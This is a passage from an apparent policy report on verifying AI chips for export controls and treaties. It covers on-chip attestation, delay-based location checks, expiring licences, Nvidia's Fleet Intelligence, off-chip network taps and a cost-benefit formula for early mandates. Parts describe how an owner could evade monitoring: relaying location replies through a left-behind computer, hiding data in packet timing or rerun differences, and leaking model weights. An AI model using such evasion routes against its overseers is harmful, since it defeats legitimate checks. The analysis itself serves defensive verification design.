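Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has at least a working prototype. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is a concept with no clear way to build it. Some of the 20, such as physical inspections, need no special chip. The table lists seven on-chip features, from most modest to most ambitious, each with Ansari's rating of the closest mechanism.

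| Feature | What it does | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Proves which chip is answering | Near-term, as part of a chip registry |
| Firmware attestation | Proves which firmware the chip is running | Near-term using commercial technology; requires R&D to withstand a state |
| Location verification | Limits how far the chip can be from known servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
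| Compute metering | Counts the calculations the chip performs | Requires R&D |
| Signed records of workloads | Let a Verifier check what the chip computed | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Slow or stop the chip unless someone renews its permission | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling | Lets an outside party switch the chip off | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

Compute metering would help enforce limits on how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its arithmetic, but Ansari thinks they would be weak against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. Another design scatters small security circuits across the chip, each keeping its own count. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the H100's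 80 billion transistors. Nobody has manufactured this design or tested it against physical attack.

Signed records of workloads would go further and show what the calculations were for. In one proposal, the chip's firmware regularly saves a snapshot of the model during training and computes its hash. The developer also records which data the model saw between snapshots. An inspector can then rerun a short stretch of training and check that it leads from one snapshot to the next. Ansari notes that researchers have not yet proved such schemes secure, or made them efficient enough for the largest training runs.

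Expiring licences would restrict the chip as well as report on it. In the most detailed design Ansari describes, the chip generates a random number and a licensing authority signs a licence that includes it. The chip checks the signature using a public key in its permanent memory, then adds the licence's allowance to its balance. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because each one contains a new random number. Every computation reduces the balance, and the chip stops working properly when the balance reaches zero.

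RAND's version, called offline licensing, is gentler. A chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal speed, so a job that usually takes a day would take 100 days. The RAND researchers compare this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor. Intel's scheme shows that a company can sell chips with locked features, but a lock that enforced a treaty would have to hold against a government, not just deter ordinary customers.

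Ansari identifies six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Four require R&D: compute metering, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEGs and off-switches built into the chip. The other two are physical inspections, which are possible now, and controls on chip factories and their equipment, some of which are already in force. A treaty could therefore use some verification methods from the start, but few of them would be on the chip. These assessments are Ansari's own reading of published work, and secret or proprietary projects may be further along.

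### How location verification works

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). Suppose a server in a known place sends a chip a random number and gets the signed reply 1 ms later. The signal has travelled there and back, so the chip can be at most 100 km away. A 5 ms round trip would put it within 500 km. The random number stops the owner from preparing the reply in advance.

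The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner could also slow the replies on purpose. Such delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A chip could look nearer than it is only if someone had moved its key to another device. A cautious Verifier would allow for radio links, because signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per ms. The limit for a 1 ms reply would then be about 150 km.

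Transformer gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip were in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a server in Singapore got its reply in 2 ms, the chip would have to be within 200 km of Singapore. Hainan, China's large southern island, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there through fibre would take nearly 20 ms, so even a crude measurement would rule out China. The margin is smaller near China's border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so if a server there got a reply in 3 ms, the chip could be in Vietnam or China. Adding servers helps, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

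*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, calls delay-based schemes the most promising kind of location verification. Ansari considers them harder to fool than satellite positioning. A nearby transmitter can imitate a satellite's signal, but no transmitter can make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The IAPS researchers thought several dozen servers would be enough, while AI Frontiers cites research showing that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. Petrie, a co-author of the flexHEG report who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that adding the feature would not take Nvidia much work.

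Signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET report described in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account of the report. To confirm that a chip is within 20 miles of a server, the Verifier would need a reply in about a third of a millisecond. That requires a nearby server and a fast connection, so 20-mile accuracy is probably unrealistic for most sites.

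### Fleet Intelligence

The largest known use of location checks on AI chips is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first described the service in December 2025, calling it "opt-in" and presenting it mainly as a way to spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds outside the US just over six months later.

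Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent sends data about the machine's condition to a cloud service but cannot change the machine's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can see what it collects. The service also checks each chip's attestation once a day or whenever the customer asks.

The public knows less about how the tool locates chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* relays a report that the tool times signals to Nvidia's own servers, but Nvidia's technical introduction does not explain the method. The delay limits how far away the chip can be only if the chip itself signs the timed replies. If the agent answers without involving the chip, the delay limits only the distance to the computer running the agent, which a smuggler could leave behind in a permitted country.

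Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper chip, can produce attestations, as Gu and colleagues showed, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s. The restriction therefore seems to come from the service rather than the chip. While it lasts, a cloud company could install Fleet Intelligence on its H100s without giving auditors any signed proof from the chips themselves.

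Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that a location method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and signal timing meet all four conditions. Inventory management tools do not meet the security condition. Fleet Intelligence began as something close to an inventory tool, so by CSET's standard its value against smugglers depends on how well Nvidia has secured the signal timing.

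### Why a simple feature is a safer first step

A simple feature gives an attacker less to exploit and is easier to withdraw. If Fleet Intelligence turned out to leak customers' data, Nvidia could drop the requirement and customers could remove the agent, but nobody could remove an expiring licence enforced by the chip's circuits. In the design Ansari describes, the authority's public key is in permanent memory. Anyone who stole the matching private key could issue licences for every chip of that design, and nobody could replace the key on chips already sold.

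A location check is also unusually easy to test. Testers can put a chip in a known place, try to make it appear somewhere else, and see whether the system detects the deception. It is harder to test whether a developer's records of a month-long training run are complete, because the testers would need to know about everything the developer might have left out.

Ansari hopes that simple features will lead to harder ones. Countries would begin with domestic rules that rely on tools such as cloud companies' records. Pairs of states would then use location tracking and attestation to check on each other. A wider treaty, with the most demanding mechanisms, would come last. Ansari says that nuclear arms control developed in a similar order, from agreements between the US and the Soviet Union to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the two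 countries first agreed limits on their long-range missiles. Building the easier mechanisms first is still sensible, but the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect the harder ones to follow.

### What simple features cannot check

A treaty on AI would probably limit what people do with chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule allowing developers to widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security. A chip's identity, firmware and location would not show whether a developer had followed that rule.

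A chip's location also cannot show who is renting it, which matters for export controls. The US Commerce Department now has rules on such remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. The same problem arises in the Gulf, where American technology companies have made deals with state investment funds to build AI data centres. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* cites those deals in arguing that the proposed law does not fit the way companies deploy chips.

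However, treaty designers do want to know where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them, on-chip verification in four, kill switches in four and offline licensing in three. A location check could help keep such a registry up to date. But Koopmanschap and Barten assign registries to only one of the inspectors' three jobs, which is making sure that new chips go to monitored sites. The other two are preventing forbidden work at those sites and finding chips that owners hid before the agreement began. If a chip stopped responding to location checks, inspectors would know that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

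Even for the registry, location checks that are accurate enough for export controls may not be accurate enough for a treaty. They can distinguish Malaysia from China, but a treaty might need to distinguish a monitored data centre from an unmonitored one across town. Moving a chip 1 km farther from a server adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary network variation could easily hide. The Verifier could install a server inside every monitored building. Inspectors with that much access could also count the chips by hand, although the server would keep checking after they left.

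### Whether a simple feature stays simple

Fleet Intelligence went from opt-in to required in less than a year. Nvidia may also have tightened its terms in other ways. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Customers who accepted the original tool had no say in the new requirement. They can refuse it in principle, but Nvidia's market lead makes that difficult.

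So far, Nvidia has changed who must use the tool but has not announced any change that would let the tool restrict a chip. People who fear such a change can point to the supporters' own plans. The IAPS researchers present location verification as a foundation for further governance mechanisms. One of their ideas, which Ansari cites, is "region locking", in which a chip loses functions if nobody can verify its location. The Chip Security Act also provides for enhanced mechanisms later.

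A software feature that is easy to withdraw is also easy to extend. A manufacturer that can remove a location check through an update could use another update to add a rule that slows the chip when the check fails. Ansari notes that developers could similarly adapt the H100's existing counters by setting maximum values according to a licence. These cheap versions would be weaker than purpose-built circuits, but an honest customer would have no way around them. Customers could protect themselves by refusing updates, but they would then miss security fixes.

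A clear legal limit would help, but the current bill appears to provide a weaker one than its supporters suggest. The CAIS Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require it. Congress could offer stronger protection by banning regulators from using the location system to restrict chips without new legislation. That ban would also make the system less useful to people who want to develop it into a tool for enforcing a treaty. They could answer that states joining a treaty would be giving new consent.

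### Whether the easy work displaces the hard work

Governments might adopt location checks and then treat verification as solved. Writing about the Chip Security Act, CSIS asks whether controls embedded in chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after chips ship, but a regulator with a small budget might be tempted to replace site visits with remote monitoring.

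Ansari's four research priorities are compute metering, proof of training, flexHEGs and hardware-enforced licences. Engineers running a location system would learn some things that apply to all four, such as how to manage millions of keys and how to resolve a dispute when an honest chip fails a check, but they would not learn how to count computations without double-counting or how to detect a training run that a developer had left out of its records.

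Nobody has shown that simple features draw effort away from harder ones, but existing treaty proposals suggest that attention can be uneven. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals concentrate on controlling chips at monitored sites and pay less attention to finding hidden ones, the job they expect to become impossible first. The research programme that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would cost about $30 million, roughly the price of 1,000 H100s, so money need not be the obstacle. Congress could fund that research in the same law that required location checks and give it separate deadlines, so that progress on the harder mechanisms would not depend on continued interest once the tracking worked.

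## The case for keeping verification outside the chip

Some supporters of verification think the AI chip is the wrong place to begin. They would leave existing chips unchanged and add separate devices around them to monitor the data going in and out, or the power the chips draw. Baker and colleagues made the main argument for this in July 2025.

### One chip with two jobs

A chip with built-in verification has to run its owner's computations and report accurately on them. Buyers mostly pay for the computing. Baker and colleagues point out that tightening the security of the reporting can mean delaying the whole chip, replacing it or changing its suppliers, all of which a manufacturer has commercial reasons to resist. If engineers found a weakness in the circuit that guards the chip's secret key six months before launch, fixing it would delay a product worth billions of dollars. If the key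 were in a separate monitor, the fix would delay only the monitor.

The paper concludes that without a major effort, possibly including the replacement of millions of chips, on-chip mechanisms, especially complex ones, "will likely have irreparable design flaws" that let owners get around them. This judgement is based partly on security weaknesses in current chips. But the paper also allows that existing features may turn out to be secure enough, and that the major effort may be feasible later, once states are already using other verification methods. It is therefore mainly an argument for putting those other methods in place first.

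A separate device does not have to compete on computing speed, so its designers can keep it simple, publish the design and let both sides' experts examine it. The Prover can scan the devices and take a random sample apart to check that nobody has added anything. Openness may also attract better adversarial testing, which AI chips have mostly gone without. The evidence for this is an anecdote about one laboratory. An expert told Baker and colleagues that the laboratory does "90%" of its adversarial testing on open-source hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its developers are more willing to change it.

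Separation does not make a device secure, however. The Intel module that a graduate student broke in 2020 was itself a dedicated security device.

Baker and colleagues describe two main kinds of off-chip device. Network taps copy data travelling between chips or servers, and the Verifier compares it with what the Prover says the chips were doing. Analog sensors measure things like power use. If the chips drew much more power than the declared work needed, they may have been doing something else as well.

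### Monitoring the traffic around existing chips

The most detailed recent design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) aims for a system that states could install in existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. The target cost is less than 10% of that of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

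Suppose a user sends a question to a monitored group of AI servers. A tap on the network cable copies all traffic, including the question and the answer, and hashes it. The Prover keeps the data, and the Verifier receives only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the contents.

Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the Prover to produce the matching data. The data goes into a sealed set of computers inside the Prover's data centre. If any data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the Prover fails the check. Otherwise, at least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, each rerun the computation and test it against the agreed rules. A verdict leaves the sealed set only if the clusters agree.

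This arrangement does not require a chip that both sides trust, which Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. In Cankaya's design, the parts that both sides must inspect are much simpler. An optical splitter, for example, consists of strands of glass fused together so that light entering one strand leaves through two. With a splitter on the Verifier's line, the Prover can see everything the tap sends and confirm that it consists only of correct hashes.

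Random checks keep the workload manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the Verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the Verifier has a 96% chance of catching a Prover who falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records there are.

But 0.1% of a large fleet's requests can still be a lot. The online version of Cankaya's draft uses the example of 200,000 chips handling about 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1% would be 17 million. If the Prover misused only one request in a million, or 17,000 a day, 3,200 daily checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one on any given day and a 69% chance over a year, assuming that checking a misused request always reveals the misuse. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large violations than occasional ones, although Cankaya also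 hopes to catch forbidden uses of permitted models.

### What the fingerprinting design adds

Even if the traffic is hashed, the Prover could hide messages in details that nobody keeps, such as the exact timing of data packets or arbitrary numbers in their headers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway for the edge of the data centre that overwrites those numbers and sends packets on a fixed schedule (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

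The replacement numbers have to be random, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them too. The gateway therefore uses a digital coin toss, in which each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side controls the result, and both can confirm through splitters that the gateway uses it.

The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months with cheap parts, but its authors have not yet built one. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The paper does cite existing network equipment that performs similar tasks at full speed.

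The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. Rerunning a computation can give a slightly different result, so the checks have to tolerate small differences, and the Prover could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

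Exact reruns would close most of this gap. One commenter on the online draft objected that exact reruns would require freezing or constantly rechecking every piece of software in the data centre. Cankaya replied that several widely used systems for inference (running a finished model) already give identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya would probably start with inference and audit finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

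Even a perfect gateway would not stop the Prover from running a forbidden computation, but it would make the results hard to get out. That is probably enough if the computation is meant to produce a model for use elsewhere. It helps less if the Prover only needs a short answer.

### Guards, inspectors and access

All of this fails if data can leave by another route, such as a hidden radio or the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors around each group of eight server racks to hold any leak to a few kilobits per second. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The parts for each group would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks.

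The leak through the model's answers would be much larger. A group of eight racks holds 576 chips. Their share of the 40 megabits would be about 115 kilobits per second, more than 20 times the rate in MIRI's example. Better enclosures would do little to reduce this leak until reruns are exact.

The cost of parts also excludes guards and inspectors, who would sometimes have to take equipment apart. MIRI estimates that destroying a sample of ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. If someone had tampered with 1% of the racks, destroying ten would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require destroying about 300, which would cost $1.2 billion at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million each. MIRI suggests destroying only selected components, which would be cheaper, and expects the threat of a teardown to deter some cheating by itself.

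Access may be harder to get than money, because the Prover would have to let a rival's equipment and inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings. States might agree to this in a treaty, but smugglers would not. Off-chip monitoring therefore cannot replace the location checks in the Chip Security Act, which are meant to find chips that have gone somewhere unknown. Even under a treaty, the taps would reveal nothing about data centres that the Prover has not declared, a problem Cankaya leaves to others.

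### Less insight, and unfinished technology

An on-chip mechanism could directly record what code and data a chip uses. A device outside the chip has to infer this, and Baker and colleagues expect the margin of error to leave some computing unaccounted for. They think off-chip devices would best suit the early years of an agreement, because dangerous systems are likely to need less computing over time, so more dangerous activity could go undetected within the same margin of error.

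Moving the taps closer to the chips would help, but it would lose some of the advantages of working outside them. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) that the initial cost of taps at the data centre's edge is less than 0.01% of the cost of the whole facility, compared with around 0.2% to 1.5% for optical taps inside. The short copper links between neighbouring chips would be harder still to tap, requiring the manufacturers' cooperation and at least a year of preparation. A Verifier who wanted to see everything would therefore still have to wait for companies like Nvidia to change their products.

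A simpler option is to restrict how much data groups of chips can exchange, without reading any of it. Large training runs need far more communication between chips than inference does. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished the two. The limits could support a rule against training, but they could not show whether a Prover was using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

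Practical work has started on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with rerun computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures.

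False alarms are another unsolved problem. A mismatch could mean cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. If 0.1% of honest records failed, 3,200 checks a day would produce about three false alarms. Commenters on Cankaya's draft worry that a cheater could go unnoticed once the Verifier got used to dismissing mismatches. Cankaya says the two sides must agree on an investigation procedure beforehand, but does not propose one.

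### Whether this answers the objection

Off-chip devices can be rushed too. Cankaya's deadline of weeks or months leaves little time for hostile testing, and MIRI's enclosure design came out of three weeks of research. A badly tested gateway could leak a company's secrets or interrupt its service, and the publicity could hurt verification as much as a faulty chip would.

The main difference between verification hardware outside the chip and inside it is the price of fixing a mistake. For a $10 billion data centre, Cankaya's estimates imply less than $1 million for taps at the edge and $20 million to $150 million for optical taps inside the data centre. Replacing a whole set of edge taps would be a minor expense, whereas a flaw in the silicon could mean replacing the AI chips themselves. Both sides would also have to vet the new devices and supervise their installation, and a state that benefited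 from the flaw might be slow to approve a replacement.

Mistakes in the checking software would be even easier to correct, because Cankaya's design separates recording from checking. The Verifier could re-examine old records with better software if the Prover had kept the data. But no later improvement could recover traffic that a faulty tap had missed, so rushing the checking software is less risky than rushing the taps. States also have less reason to rush new circuits into chips, since they could fit taps around chips already sold if they knew where those chips were.

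The two approaches can also work together. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending the attestation features in today's chips to cover a whole data centre, and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. This would use on-chip features without relying on them alone, but it would still depend on the manufacturers' keys and firmware, a dependence that Cankaya's design tries to avoid.

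## When acting early is worth the risk: a worked comparison

A government has to decide when to start requiring a verification mechanism, whether it sits inside the chip or outside it. Both sides accept that a first design may fail, but they disagree about how likely that is, whether engineers could fix it, and how much harm a failure would do. A simple formula shows which of these disagreements matter most.

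### The formula

Suppose a government can require an early design now or wait for a better one. Let *q* be the chance that the early design holds up against the people trying to defeat it. If it does not hold, let *r* be the chance that engineers can repair it in use. The chance of ending up with working verification is then:

*s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Let *V* be the value of having working verification before the later design is ready, and let *D* be the expected value of the later design. If the early design fails and nobody repairs it, a share *d* of *D* is lost, for instance because governments no longer trust verification hardware. Let *C* be the total loss from the money spent on the early design and from slower chips.

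A government that waits can expect *D*. A government that acts early pays *C*. With probability *s*, it gets *V* and later the whole of *D*. With probability 1 − *s*, it gets nothing from the early design and only (1 − *d*) of *D* later. Because *D* appears on both sides of the comparison, most of it cancels out, and acting early is better when:

*V*·*s* > *D*·*d*·(1 − *s*) + *C*

The left side is the benefit the government can expect from the early design. The right side is the expected damage to the later design, plus the cost.

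### Two invented cases

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. In both cases *V* and *D* are 1 and *C* is 0.1.

In the first case, the early design has a 30% chance of holding, engineers could repair half of all failures, and an unrepaired failure would destroy half the value of later designs. The chance of working verification is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The benefit of 0.65 is well above the damage and cost of 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.275, so the government should act early. A software location check might roughly fit this case.

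In the second case, *q* and *r* are both 0.1 and a failure would destroy all the value of later designs. The chance of working verification is 0.19, while the damage and cost come to 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91, so the government should wait. This case is closer to Baker and colleagues' pessimistic view of complex on-chip mechanisms.

The table shows what happens when each case borrows one number from the other. Each cell compares the benefit with the damage and cost.

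| Number borrowed | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 against 0.275: act | 0.19 against 0.91: wait |
| *q*, chance of holding | 0.55 against 0.325: act | 0.37 against 0.73: wait |
| *r*, chance of repair | 0.37 against 0.415: wait | 0.55 against 0.55: tie |
| *d*, damage to later designs | 0.65 against 0.45: act | 0.19 against 0.505: wait |

The chance of repair is the only factor that reverses the first case or brings the second to a tie, partly because the cases differ more in *r* than in *q*. The formula treats *q* and *r* alike, since avoiding a flaw counts as much as fixing one. But designs probably differ a great deal in *r*, because manufacturers can replace most firmware and cannot replace circuits.

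The chance of working verification needed to justify acting early depends on the damage *d*. It is at least 40% in the first case and 55% in the second, but 10% would be enough if a failure did no harm to later designs. Even the second case would favour acting early if a failure destroyed less than about 11% of the later value, so the argument against acting early depends heavily on the claim that failures do lasting damage.

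The values of *V* and *D* also matter, and they depend strongly on people's views about AI. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years, as Rehman does, will value early verification highly and place little value on a design that may arrive too late. Even so, *V* would have to be nearly five times *D* before the second case favoured acting early.

*V* also depends on how long the early period lasts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to spread through the world's stock. If a first design took four years to spread and a better one could be in place after six, the first would provide only two years of extra verification. In the first case, acting early is not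 worthwhile if *V* is below about 0.42.

### The value of learning before committing

Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, often using the example of land that someone can develop now or later but can never restore. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that people who ignore the chance of learning more will undervalue waiting. They leave out quasi-option value, often just called option value, which is the value of being able to use later information because one has not yet committed.

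Suppose a hostile test could reliably show whether the early design would end up working in each of the two invented cases. In the first case, the design would pass 65% of the time, and the government would then gain *V* − *C*, or 0.9. Otherwise, the government would drop the design and lose nothing. The expected value of testing first would therefore be 0.585, compared with 0.375 for acting at once. Testing first would still be slightly better even if it used up 30% of the early period's value. In the second case, testing first would turn an expected loss of 0.72 into an expected gain of 0.17.

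Real tests are less reliable than this. For example, a graduate student broke a certified Intel module. The calculation also assumes that somebody runs the test. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) points out that postponing a decision has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Waiting five years would produce none of these gains if nobody attacked the design during that time.

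Even when more information is coming, an irreversible step can be right if its early benefits are large enough, so option value doesn't always justify waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original paper's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

The case for waiting is weaker when people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. Biologists, by contrast, can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land. Gans (2024) applies the same distinction to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

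To put simple numbers on Gans's model, suppose that adopting a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but may also cause harm of 3 in each. If nobody can learn whether the technology is harmful, adoption makes sense only when the chance of harm is below one third. If full adoption in the first period would reveal the harm, and the government could then withdraw the technology, adoption makes sense up to a chance of one half (ignoring any preference for earlier benefits). Between one third and one half, the government accepts an expected loss in the first period because it can withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. If it could not withdraw, full adoption would again make sense only below one third, although adopting on a smaller scale could still be worthwhile. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about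 the risks over time and find that adoption should be gradual.

Researchers can find some flaws in verification hardware without a mandate. For example, a laboratory can buy one chip and try to extract its secret key. But a laboratory with one chip cannot measure how often false alarms would interrupt a cluster of thousands, or how smugglers would respond to location checks. Learning that requires some deployment, though perhaps only a small one.

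That suggests a third choice besides acting and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari, an investor, also finds that faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. The same reasoning applies to a chip whose verification circuits can't be updated. In the first case above, waiting becomes the better choice if the later design is worth more than about three times as much as the early one.

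### Why irreversibility counts on both sides

A flawed circuit stays in the chip, as opponents of haste emphasise, but a government that waits cannot recall the chips that companies sell in the meantime. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict in climate policy. If a government makes power stations install pollution filters, the owners cannot recover the money if the filters prove unnecessary, which favours waiting. However, greenhouse gases released during the delay stay in the air for many years, which favours acting.

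In Pindyck's basic model, more uncertainty about the harm from pollution raises the level of harm that would justify acting. The model assumes that information arrives as time passes, whatever the government does. This is optimistic for chip security, where flaws can go unnoticed for years if nobody looks for them.

The number of unmonitored chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the stock kept tripling every year, a two-year delay would make the unmonitored stock nine times as large.

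Rapid growth also shrinks the share of old chips once a requirement begins. If every new chip carried the mechanism and the stock kept tripling each year, unmonitored chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two, whether the requirement began in 2027 or 2029. A delay would do much more harm if growth slowed soon afterwards, because most of the world's chips would then lack the mechanism until they wore out. Epoch AI sees no guarantee of rapid growth after 2026, and notes that spending on AI already consumes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.

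Even a ninth of a very large stock may be more than enough to train a prohibited model, so treaty drafters have to consider the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues especially value mechanisms that engineers can retrofit, and consider those that require major changes to the chip less promising. A retrofit would make the delay partly reversible.

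Chips with a flawed verification mechanism and chips with no mechanism both eventually leave service, but some of the consequences could last longer. Distrust of verification might persist after the faulty chips are gone, and anyone with the weights of a model trained on unmonitored chips could keep copying them. These effects are harder to estimate than the number of chips, but they may matter more.

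### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, other technologies and institutions depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. Engineers could easily have changed its design in 1908, but nobody could have predicted its effect on air pollution.

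The dilemma does not settle when to act on verification hardware, because it applies both to AI chips and to the mechanism built into them. The chips are easier to control while a few companies make them and the stock is relatively small, which supports acting early. But the mechanism is also a new technology. Its designers know least about its flaws before anyone uses it, and would find it hardest to change once it was in millions of chips.

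Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes are quick and cheap to find and cheap to fix. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that when nobody can estimate the cost of correction in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that less money would be lost if the decision proved wrong. A software location check fits this advice much better than a new circuit.

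Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. The formula supports Collingridge in the second invented case, where raising the chance of repair from 10% to 50% would be worth 0.72, or about seven times the assumed cost of the mechanism. But it also supports Croy, because that figure depends on estimates of *q* and *d*, the sort of prediction that Collingridge thought impossible at an early stage. Croy more modestly recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

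### Secret breaks and partial success

The formula assumes that everyone eventually finds out whether the mechanism works, which may not hold. O'Gara and colleagues divide attackers into three groups. The first group spends little and strongly wants to avoid discovery, covert attackers spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and open attackers do not care who knows. A covert attacker would hide a successful break, so nobody would repair it, and the Verifier would continue to trust false reports.

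Suppose that in the first case people discover only half of the flaws, and engineers can repair half of those. The chance of working verification then falls from 65% to 47.5%, and the chance of a secret break is 35%. Even if the break never became public and so didn't damage trust, acting early would be a mistake if the harm from the break were more than about 0.8 times the benefit of working verification. That much harm seems more plausible under a treaty, where an overconfident Verifier might cut back its inspections, than under export controls.

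Allowing for partial success strengthens the case for acting early. The formula assigns no value to a broken mechanism, but an imperfect location check can still help against smuggling. If a broken mechanism kept at least about 45% of its value and did correspondingly less damage to trust, acting early would be better even in the second case.

The chance that a feature holds, *q*, depends on the attacker, so a government should estimate it separately for each use. It could reasonably require a feature for export controls now while refusing to rely on it for a treaty. But the two decisions are not fully independent, because if a state were widely reported to have broken the feature, chip buyers could also lose confidence in the export-control version.

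## Whether a state that holds the chips could defeat them

It is hardest to estimate how likely a verification feature is to withstand attack when the feature enforces a treaty, because the party with the most reason to break it also owns the chips. A state can take a chip to a laboratory, destroy it and start again with another, while a foreign hacker working over a network may get only a few attempts before someone notices. In 2025, researchers showed that anyone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat protections that Nvidia's confidential computing depends on.

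### What possession gives the attacker

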